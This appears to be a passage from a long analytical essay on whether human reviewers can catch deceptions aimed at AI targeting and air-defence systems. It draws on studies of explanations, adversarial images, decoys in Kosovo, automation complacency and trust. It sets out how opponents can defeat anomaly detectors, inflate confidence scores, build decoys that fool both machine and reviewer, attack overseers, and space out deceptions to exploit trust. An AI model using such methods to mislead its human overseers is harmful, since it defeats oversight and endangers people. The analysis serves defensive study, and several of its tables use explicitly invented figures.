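Each pair of rows splits the same 240 people in a different way. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but only because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell two kinds of cases apart, was about 0.3 with or without an explanation, which is close to guessing.

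An opponent can remove that benefit by making the AI wrong more often. If the AI were wrong 75% of the time and people reacted as they did in the experiment, they would decide correctly 47.5% of the time without explanations and 46.9% with them. The separate verdicts would do more damage, and they improve decisions only when the AI is right more than about 55% of the time.

The AI's two separate verdicts changed participants' decisions only when the verdicts agreed, which participants treated as proof that the AI was right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. In real systems, agreement between independent sensors is some evidence that they are correct. But a reviewer who responds only to agreement is more easily misled when an opponent fools both sensors, and less likely to notice when the opponent fools only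 one.

Experts don't seem to gain much from saliency maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. An uninformative map may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 people in which such maps made participants worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

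Fluent explanations carry a similar risk. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an assistant that used a language model to explain an AI's advice in conversation led to severe over-reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations worked best for people who had used AI before. Even these people switched to the AI's answer 37% of the time when it was wrong, and only 51% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong. The extra detail that closed the gap in strike approvals in the Israeli experiments may have had a similar effect.

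In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when its reported certainty was high. Relying on confidence scores is sensible when they are accurate, but an opponent who can raise a score can probably also raise the chance that a reviewer approves.

None of these experiments tested trained military reviewers with deliberately altered scores or maps. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found that only nine engaged meaningfully with human factors. The effect on a weapon's reviewer must therefore be inferred mostly from two separate bodies of research.

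### Warnings that the opponent knows about

Defenders of these tools can reply that a display could also use a separate detector to flag unusual inputs, for example by comparing an image with the classifier's training images. The landmine study suggests that such a warning can be effective against an opponent who wants only to change the label.

The table shows what happens when the opponent learns about the detector. In this example, 20 of the 1,000 nominations are deceptions, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. All the figures are invented.

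| Opponent | Deceptions flagged | Ordinary nominations flagged | Deceptions among unflagged nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the detector | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 2 of 933 (0.2%) |
| Has adapted to it | 2 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 18 of 949 (1.9%) |

A nomination without a flag is ten times safer than average in the first row but hardly safer in the second. A reviewer who has learned to relax when there is no flag will probably still do so in the second case.

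Attacks on real detectors suggest that this concern is justified. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a network whose estimates of its own uncertainty normally helped separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Attacks that raised its uncertainty about familiar images made those estimates nearly useless for this purpose. Against a weapon, the same approach would produce false warnings about real targets until reviewers rejected too many of those targets or stopped paying attention to the warnings.

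Some systems give a short list of possible labels instead of a score, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one, say, 95% of the time. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the ones engineers used to calibrate the system. An attacker can break that assumption, so that the list leaves out the right label or becomes too long to be useful.

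Engineers can make confidence scores somewhat more robust by training several models separately and averaging their scores, so that disagreement lowers the result. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among the labels that a user would accept, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. Their attack, when prepared on similar models, raised this rate from 7% to 46% for a single model and from 6% to 38% for a group of five models of the same design. When the attacker prepared it on models of other designs, the group's error rate rose only to 29%. Keeping the designs secret therefore helps, but the attack made the scores much less reliable even when the attacker used the wrong designs.

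Engineers can also make confidence scores and saliency maps harder to attack. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the calculation behind a saliency map made it substantially harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. Sournac and colleagues trained classifiers on images altered to distort the classifiers' uncertainty, and accuracy and scores both held up better than with earlier methods. Lu and colleagues partly restored CLIP's calibration in a similar way. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step toward proving how far small changes to a medical image can disturb calibration. These methods limit the effect of small alterations to an image, but none would stop a classifier from giving a high score to a realistic decoy.

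A third approach is to give the reviewer facts to check. Instead of "tank, 95%", the display might list a warm engine and fresh tracks leading to the vehicle, with links to the thermal image and yesterday's photograph. Some evidence suggests that this helps people reject errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's wrong claims less accurate, and its right claims more accurate, when the claims linked to the steps behind them than when they had no explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), apparently based on the same fact-checking experiment as the result about certainty, found that explanations tied to specific evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice. It cautions that people may miss misleading explanations when the evidence is longer or more complex.

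An opponent who knows which facts the display reports can fake them, for instance by putting a heater in the decoy and driving a truck up to it. But this takes work for every decoy, and each fake must also fool a reviewer who checks the underlying image. An opponent who can influence the software that writes the explanation may not need the heater. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted deliberately misleading explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations. A reviewer who reads a false "engine warm" has one more reason to approve the strike, unless they open the thermal image and see that the engine is cold.

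## Can one deception fool both the machine and its reviewer?

A decoy tank with a heater inside has to fool both the software that labels it and the person who checks the thermal image. Many deceptions fool only one of them, and the value of human review depends largely on which one they fool.

A machine-only deception, like the turtle labeled as a rifle, fools the software but looks absurd or harmless to a person. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal article on tricks against military AI, Kwik (2024) notes that the classifier's confidence stayed at about 90% even when the turtle was turned around. A person-only deception fools the reviewer but not the software. For example, a painted wooden tank might look right to the eye but be too cold for a thermal classifier to nominate. Other deceptions fool both the software and the reviewer.

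The table follows 100 false targets of each kind. All the figures are invented.

| The deception fools | False targets nominated | Share the reviewer approves | False targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Only the person | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Both | 80 | 75% | 60 |

Without a reviewer, the weapon would attack everything the machine nominated. Review prevents 81 of 90 attacks in the top row but only 20 of 80 in the bottom row. In the middle row, the software provides most of the protection, but a deception that fools only the person can also lead a reviewer to refuse an attack on a real launcher disguised as a truck.

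The same object can belong in different rows depending on what the reviewer sees. Kwik imagines an opponent at a market handing out bags with a pattern that makes a guard turret's software mistake them for weapons. A reviewer with sharp video would see shoppers, but one with a grainy picture might see people carrying dark objects. Kwik stresses that people often can't perceive such patterns. That makes the attack hard to detect, but a reviewer who recognizes the bags can catch the error without detecting the attack.

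### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid their tanks and set out decoys. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls flying 28 missions there in an A-10 attack jet and seeing more decoys as the war went on. A-10 pilots searched by eye and with binoculars, usually from above 10,000 feet, so the campaign is evidence about human observers working without a classifier.

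Nobody agrees on how much the pilots hit. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, sets out three rival counts.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled artillery | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Staff, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Joint Staff's slide did not specify whether its figures meant destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. NATO's assessors counted a strike as successful if at least two sources supported it, such as a pilot's report, cockpit video, satellite or aerial images, or an inspection of the site. Newsweek used data from a team that had searched for wrecks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* objected that Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of that team's findings. The Newsweek side replied in a letter to the magazine that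 the team's planned briefing to NATO had been canceled because it contradicted what leaders had told the public.

The evidence suggests that Yugoslavia lost fairly few tanks. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed a drop from 1,025 tanks to 1,016 over the year, though it had reasons to misreport the numbers.

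The Independent published NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Assessors found 26 wrecks, validated another 67 hits from multiple sources, and identified 19 reports as duplicates. They found that nine targets were decoys and could not confirm the other 60 strikes. Excluding duplicates, at least 9 of 162 strikes (6%) hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike also hit a decoy, the total would be 69 (43%).

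Even that upper figure assumes that NATO's 93 hits were all real. A pilot's report and the video from the same cockpit count as two sources, but a good decoy would fool both. Decoys don't necessarily explain the whole gap between 93 and 14, though. *Disjointed War* suggests that some weapons missed and that crews repaired some of the damaged vehicles. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* quotes Newsweek as saying that the bombs blew up "hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys", which gives no separate number for decoys.

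These figures show that trained pilots under orders to identify their targets positively still bombed some decoys. The figures are not catch rates, because nobody counted the decoys that pilots recognized and left alone. The pilots were high up, moving fast and sometimes under fire, so an analyst with a steady, magnified picture would probably do better.

### Altered pictures that also affect people

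Danks's claim that people are strongly robust to attacks on AI concerns a different kind of deception, the adversarial example. Several laboratories have tested the claim directly.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They had the classifiers first blur each picture roughly as the eye does, so that the alterations would rely on detail a person could see. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between the two animals. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same alteration added upside down, which adds as much noise but rarely fools a classifier.

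People made more mistakes with the real alterations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which apparently reports the same data, puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The alterations also pushed people toward the intended wrong answer. When Elsayed and colleagues showed, for example, an airplane altered toward "dog" and allowed only the answers "dog" and "cat", people chose "dog" more than half the time.

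But the altered pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the upside-down controls. Some of the extra mistakes may have happened because the alteration covered a useful part of the animal.

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph might show an omelet, so neither answer was wrong. With the faintest alterations, people picked the version altered toward the category they were asked about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that had not been used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. Stronger alterations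 raised the human rate by a few percentage points. But when the researchers showed single pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors.

A target reviewer's task is much closer to that last task. A two-point preference between two omelets shows that human and machine vision have something in common, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer would approve a false target. An effect that small might matter when the image is so unclear that the reviewer could decide either way.

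Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far larger effect. They designed their alterations using hardened classifiers, which engineers had trained on altered pictures to make them harder to fool. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
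| Elsayed and colleagues | About 0.07 seconds | 4 to 9 points more wrong answers |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, single pictures | No limit | 13.5% wrong, against 8.9% for controls |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs, faintest alteration | No limit | 52% chose the predicted picture (chance 50%); no answer was wrong |
| Gaziv and colleagues, any wrong animal | 0.2 seconds | About 90% no longer named the original animal |
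| Gaziv and colleagues, one chosen wrong animal | 0.2 seconds | 60% named it (chance about 11%) |

The result changed little when people had from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds to look, though a strike analyst might have minutes. Alterations developed using an ordinary classifier, by contrast, hardly affected people. Danks's claim therefore holds up well for the attacks that were familiar when he wrote, but not for every attack a computer can find.

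A picture of a dog altered until most people see a frog has arguably become a picture of a frog, in which case these pictures did not fool anyone. Elsayed and colleagues shared this concern and kept their alterations small enough that a person with time would still see the original. The objection matters less for a weapon. If someone alters a picture of a bus until everybody sees a missile launcher, the picture works as a decoy, because the vehicle on the road is still a bus. However, an opponent would have to control the image file to do this, and Gaziv and colleagues did not test painted or printed objects.

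The work does suggest that hardening a classifier removes many of the attacks people would have spotted, but the ones that still succeed may look more convincing to a person.

Hardening doesn't remove all the errors that only machines make, however. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four hardened classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "military plane" and "garbage truck". Sixty people, with no time limit, chose between the two labels. They agreed with each of the four classifiers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while a person's answer matched the majority of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

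The four rates had to average 50%, because two classifiers disagreed on every picture and each person had to side with one of them. But no classifier did much better than the others, even on pictures where all ten viewers agreed. An opponent who knows only that a picture fools one classifier therefore has little idea whether people will make the same mistake. Since people mostly agree with one another, though, an army can easily learn a lot about the enemy's reviewers by showing a decoy to its own soldiers.

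### When the label and the setting agree

In all these experiments, people judged the pictures without knowing what the machine had decided, unlike most reviewers. Fan and colleagues similarly object in their position paper that most of the few studies involving people test whether an attack fools the person and the machine separately. They call an attack that fools only the model "only halfway successful", because success also depends on how the person responds to the model's answer. They list the task's risk, complexity and urgency, and the person's confidence, as influences on that response. Their experiment simulated users, so it can't measure how strong these effects are in real reviewers.

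A label could change what a reviewer sees as well as whom the reviewer believes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people patterns that a classifier had confidently named as objects, and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen. Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhou and Firestone also observe that some patterns "make sense" once you know the label. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel to someone who has just read "bagel".

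Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that how often people agree with the machine depends heavily on the labels they can choose from. When Zhou and Firestone's participants chose from 48 labels, they matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures (chance was 2%). Dujmović and colleagues ran their own test with four labels. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. When all four named objects with the picture's obvious feature, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One picture of a glowing orange curve, which the machine labeled a volcano, could equally have been a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

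This is good evidence that people don't see these pictures as the machine does. It is weaker evidence that reviewers would catch the machine's errors, because they usually see one label and have to think of the alternatives themselves. "Missile" might seem a reasonable name for a glowing curve if nobody mentions the lamp. People asked to guess a machine's answer did not necessarily believe it, and no experiment described here measured how often a label makes people accept an altered picture.

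The setting can add to the effect. In May 1999, Haun heard that a drone had spotted Yugoslav military vehicles moving into a large building, and that pale yellowish-green smoke had come out when other A-10s fired on it. The next day he looked for similar buildings and found a long metal barn with fresh earthen berms nearby, like those that protected tanks, and muddy tracks leading to its doors. He described it over the radio, got permission from the air operations center, and bombed it. It gave off smoke of the same color.

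When Haun visited the site in 2010, a witness confirmed that the berms were military, but Haun counts the strike as unsuccessful. It was the only one of the six sites he revisited where he had inferred the target from its surroundings instead of seeing it, and the only one where witnesses did not support his report. He admits that the six sites are a biased sample because they were near main roads and many decoys stood elsewhere.

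The barn incident shows how one expectation can make several ordinary details look like confirmation, much like the scenario fulfillment on USS Vincennes, though Haun does not describe the barn as a trap. It is also unclear from his account whether the operations center had any information besides his description.

An opponent can supply such details on purpose, and they then stop being evidence. Suppose 90% of real launchers have fresh tracks beside them but only 10% of decoys do. Seeing tracks then multiplies the odds that a launcher is real by nine. If the opponent starts making tracks for 90% of its decoys, they no longer help the reviewer tell the two apart. A reviewer who doesn't know about the change will still multiply the odds by nine, in addition to whatever weight they give the machine's label.

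Opponents can also interfere with the review itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that adding a human overseer gives attackers a new target. It lists four things an overseer needs, based on earlier work: enough knowledge of the system, the power to change what it does, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A convincing decoy attacks only the overseer's knowledge. Cutting communications attacks the power to intervene, and threats or bribes attack the other two.

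Their model of information flow also includes a weakness relevant to decoys. The overseer has separate software for checking the AI system's output, but that software uses data supplied by the same system. If those data are false, the overseer may receive the same error twice, first as the machine's output and then as apparent support for it. The analysis covers oversight in general, including in hospitals and public administration, and catalogs possible attacks without measuring how often they succeed.

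### Is it too expensive to fool both?

Defenders of human review can reply that having to fool a second observer makes each attempt cost more and succeed less often.

The figures in the first table support this up to a point. Suppose a pattern that fools only the machine costs the opponent 1 unit and a decoy that fools both machine and reviewer costs 3. Without a reviewer, the opponent would use patterns and pay about 1.1 units for each wrongful attack. With a reviewer, patterns cost 11 units per wrongful attack and decoys cost 5, so the opponent switches to decoys. Review makes each wrongful attack more than four times as expensive, even though the reviewer approves three-quarters of the decoys. If a decoy cost more than about 6.7 units, the opponent would use patterns instead and pay 11 units per wrongful attack.

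The reply assumes that an object has to be specially designed to fool each observer, which seems doubtful for decoys. Classifiers generally learn from pictures that people have labeled, so if an object looks like a tank to people, the software will often classify it as one too. Reznik and colleagues' results give this some support. The team also tested 17 hardened classifiers that the pictures had not been designed to fool, and these agreed with individual people 67% of the time, even though every picture was chosen to be contentious. An opponent who builds a good decoy for human eyes may therefore fool the machine with little extra effort, and without knowing anything about its design. Extra sensors make this harder, because the decoy then needs the right heat and radar echo as well as the right shape.

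The reply's strength also depends on what the opponent wants. Kwik distinguishes opponents who don't care what the weapon hits, as long as it isn't their own tanks, from those who want it to hit the defender's forces or civilians. An opponent who only wants to waste munitions can put out many cheap decoys and accept that reviewers will reject most of them. One who wants a strike on a particular friendly base has to make it look like an enemy base to a reviewer who may know the place or be able to look it up. Human review should make that much harder, unless the reviewer sees only a symbol on a map.

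## What happens to operators' trust when a reliable system comes under attack?

An opponent with a convincing decoy can choose when to use it. A reviewer who has watched a system nominate the right targets for months will probably check less carefully than one who saw it fail yesterday, so the same decoy may work better after a long period without errors. Once reviewers discover the deception, they may start rejecting real targets, which also helps the opponent.

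*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so an operator can have one without the other. They may trust a system but have no time to use it, or distrust it but approve its target because they have no other information.

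Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a system when they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject it when it is right. Lee and See add that trust should be specific, varying between the system's functions and as conditions change.

A hypothetical air-defense system labels 99% of tracks correctly on ordinary days but only 60% when an opponent spoofs its radar, which happens one day in ten. An operator whose trust matches the system's average accuracy of about 95% is slightly too suspicious on ordinary days and far too trusting on spoofing days, when most of the dangerous errors occur.

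### What 300 correct nominations can prove

Operators learn how reliable a system is mostly from exercises and quiet periods. Suppose a crew has seen 300 nominations without an error. A system with an error rate of p would produce such a run with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A higher error rate would make the run even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this bound.

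The bound applies only to cases like the 300 that the crew saw. If three of them involved deception, the only evidence about deception is three correct answers, and the upper bound for deceptive cases is 63%. Thirty deceptive cases would lower it to about 10%, and it would take 300 to reach 1%. Those cases would also have to include the tricks the opponent later uses, and the crew has seen no cases of a new kind of decoy.

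The crew also has to know that the 300 nominations were correct. In planned strikes, staff may record a destroyed decoy as a destroyed tank, which adds one to the count of error-free cases when the count should have gone back to zero.

### Steady performance and complacency

People also monitor a system less well when it performs steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this on 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 people.

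Participants used a simple flight simulator, steering with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The software normally detected and corrected them, but when it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault.

The software performed at a constant level for half the participants, catching 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had the same average number of software failures to catch.

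After the first four blocks, participants with the changeable software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the steady software caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the better and worse versions. The 1993 paper reports that the gap between the steady and changeable groups appeared after about 20 minutes.

The experiment was most like a sudden attack in its last 20 minutes, when the researchers turned the software's fault detection off completely. People used to steady software became more alert but still caught fewer faults than the others. This suggests that a crew can notice something is wrong and still not recover fully in the time an attack takes.

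In the 1993 experiments, the effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whether the software was steady or not. A reviewer with no other duties should therefore be less complacent than an operator who also handles the radio and the launchers.

The software in these experiments failed to report the faults, so the results apply most directly to a supervisor on the loop, who has to notice trouble unprompted. A reviewer who must approve each nomination at least has a reason to look at the screen. But the review that Kahn and colleagues cite found the same pattern for automation bias.

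Choosing suspicious people as reviewers might not help. Lee and See report that, in a study by the same research group, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of the failures of software whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, but say this needs more research.

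### When false targets are rare

A reviewer can also miss false targets just because they are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists replications with driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

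If target reviewers behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment, they would catch 93% of decoys in an exercise where half the nominations were false, but only 70% of the same decoys where 1% of nominations were false. Exercises with many decoys would then overstate how well review works in the months before an attack, when few nominations are false.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis of the effect, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but needed more evidence before reporting one. For a target reviewer, d′ would stay the same while c moved toward approval. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies tended to report bigger shifts, possibly because some studies with weak results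 were never published. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the original papers gave too little data.

Feedback made the shift bigger. When researchers tell people after every picture whether they were right, people keep hearing that there was no target and learn to expect none. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, which is more like target review than searching a cluttered picture is. The effect appeared only when people got feedback. Reviewers of planned strikes may rarely learn whether a target was genuine, so the effect could be weaker for them. But instructors usually tell trainees whether they were right, so a long exercise with hardly any decoys and prompt feedback might teach reviewers to expect real targets.

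Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 people look for a tool among other objects. Among those who could not correct their previous answer, the miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. Among those who could, it rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a significant increase. If that explanation is right, analysts who can withdraw an approval hours later should do much better than a crew whose missile is already in the air.

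Later evidence is less encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) studied displays that change continuously, as a radar operator's does, and attributes the effect to people requiring more evidence before they report a target, not to their giving up early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). More than one of these explanations could be true, but a correction key would do little for someone whose mind had wandered.

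The effect doesn't appear in every task. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), people cleared explosive hazards in a simulation to reach a trapped person, and they missed no more hazards when they had been led to expect few. However, every scene contained at least one hazard, and removing a harmless object took only a little time. A reviewer who refuses to engage a real missile faces far worse consequences than lost time, and so has more reason to approve.

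### How many odd tracks should make an operator suspicious?

Bayes' rule shows how an operator's earlier confidence affects how quickly they should suspect an attack. It multiplies the odds the operator started with by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

new odds of an attack = old odds × (chance of the evidence during an attack ÷ chance of it on an ordinary day)

Suppose 5% of tracks look odd on an ordinary day, for example because they first appear unusually close, and 20% do during a spoofing attack. Each odd track multiplies the odds of an attack by 4 (20% ÷ 5%). Each normal-looking track is weak evidence against an attack and multiplies the odds by 0.84 (80% ÷ 95%).

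An operator who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way would typically have to see about 50 tracks during an attack before judging it as likely as not. Even during an attack, four tracks in five look normal. A typical group of five therefore has one odd track and four normal ones, which together only double the odds, so it takes ten groups to raise them from 1 to 999 to about even. Five odd tracks in a row would have the same effect, because they multiply the odds by 1,024, but such a run is unlikely.

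| Operator's initial estimate of an attack | Odd tracks needed, if they come in a row | Odd tracks needed, if one track in five is odd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 4 (of 20 tracks) |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 7 (of 35 tracks) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 (of 50 tracks) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 14 (of 70 tracks) |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a perfectly logical operator can be slow to suspect an attack. The operator in the third row could approve several false targets before judging an attack as likely as not, without being careless or biased.

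Strong trust can slow the operator down further by changing how they interpret each track. An operator who blames bad weather for most odd tracks might think them only twice as likely during an attack as at other times. Starting from a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, that operator would need to see ten odd tracks in a row instead of five. If the opponent's false tracks look entirely normal, the operator learns nothing from them, no matter how many appear.

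However, an operator can ask for help before the chance of an attack reaches 50%. If they call another radar unit at 10%, four consecutive odd tracks are enough in the third row. With the same ratio over a longer period, they would call after seven odd tracks out of 35.

### When operators stop believing the machine

A crew that discovers an opponent has been deceiving their system should trust it less, because it has become less reliable. But they may trust it too little, or distrust parts that still work. If 20 real missiles approach and the crew wrongly refuses 5% of correct nominations, one missile gets through unopposed. If discovering two false tracks makes the crew refuse 30%, six get through, five more than before, even though nobody fired at the false tracks.

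Some laboratory evidence suggests that people can overreact when told they have missed targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers and got exaggerated reports of how many they had missed. The participants became too ready to report cancer, the reverse of the usual error. Reviewers who have just heard that decoys got past them could plausibly overreact in the same way.

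The best wartime example involves the trust of commanders rather than operators. The Army had trusted Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War, but after the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force imposed restrictions that largely disabled a working defense. Both errors, however, were accidental rather than induced by an enemy. Nobody seems to have published measurements of a crew's trust before and after an enemy deceived its weapon, so anything beyond this example is extrapolated from laboratory studies.

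Distrust can also make a crew fire when it shouldn't. A crew that has learned to doubt its displays may doubt a correct "friendly" label as easily as a false "hostile" one. On USS Vincennes, fear of a disguised attacker may have contributed to the crew's mistaken decision to fire.

Hawley and colleagues consider modern air defense too complex to run without automated help. They also warn that people who supervise automation tend to lose track of the situation and the skills they would need to do the work themselves. A crew that stops trusting its system may therefore replace a partly deceived machine with people who are out of practice.

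### Losing trust and regaining it

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, described research on how people calibrate their trust as "rather scarce". Lee and See report that in several studies, some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's performance, while other people's hardly changed.

In their position paper, Fan and colleagues argue that an opponent could target people's trust in an AI. Obvious errors limit an attack's effect, because people soon stop relying on the AI and its later errors do no harm. They simulated a person and an AI making ten decisions in a row. The AI was right 80% of the time when it wasn't under attack, and the person was right 90% of the time. The most harmful plan used only two attacks, far enough apart for the person to start trusting the AI again.

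The simulation updated trust with a weighted average:

trust after a decision = 0.8 × previous trust + 0.2 × score for the latest result

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator relies on a machine as long as trust is at least 0.7, and scores a correct nomination as 1 and an exposed deception as 0. Starting from 0.9, one exposed deception lowers trust to 0.72, and the operator keeps relying on the machine. A second lowers it to 0.58, and the operator stops. Two correct nominations then raise it to 0.73, and the operator starts relying on the machine again.

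In practice, trust probably recovers more slowly, since Fan and colleagues cite evidence that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. If an exposed deception counted twice as much in this example, the operator would stop relying on the system after the first one, and after two it would take four correct nominations to restore reliance.

The simulation's main result depends on two assumptions, that the attacks never fool the person and that a person who trusts the AI never checks its answers. Neither assumption holds for a decoy that fools both the software and a careful reviewer. An opponent with such decoys has less need to space them out, because operators may never discover the errors and so may never lose trust in the system.

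Recovery of trust also depends on the crew seeing the system get things right. After the Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003, no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so crews had no chance to see the batteries work correctly. An opponent who deliberately caused such a restriction could prolong it by occasionally sending another obvious fake.

The crew's trust may depend as much on what it knows about the cause of the errors as on the number of correct nominations. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's past performance from trust based on understanding how it works or what it is for. They conclude, mostly from research on trust between people, that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with only one. A crew that knows only that the system was wrong twice cannot tell which other labels to doubt. If the crew learns that the opponent was copying one radar's pulses, it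 can doubt tracks that only that radar has detected and keep using the rest.

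## When have people caught a false target, and how?

Stanislav Petrov, the best-known person to have rejected a machine's warning, distrusted his system because he knew it well. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. Ground radars could give the country's leaders about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

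A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that the computers rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked toward his post, according to the Sun Journal. His instructions were to rely on the computer readouts and report an attack without delay.

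### What Petrov knew apart from the alert

Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he did not completely trust it. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that this one could have.

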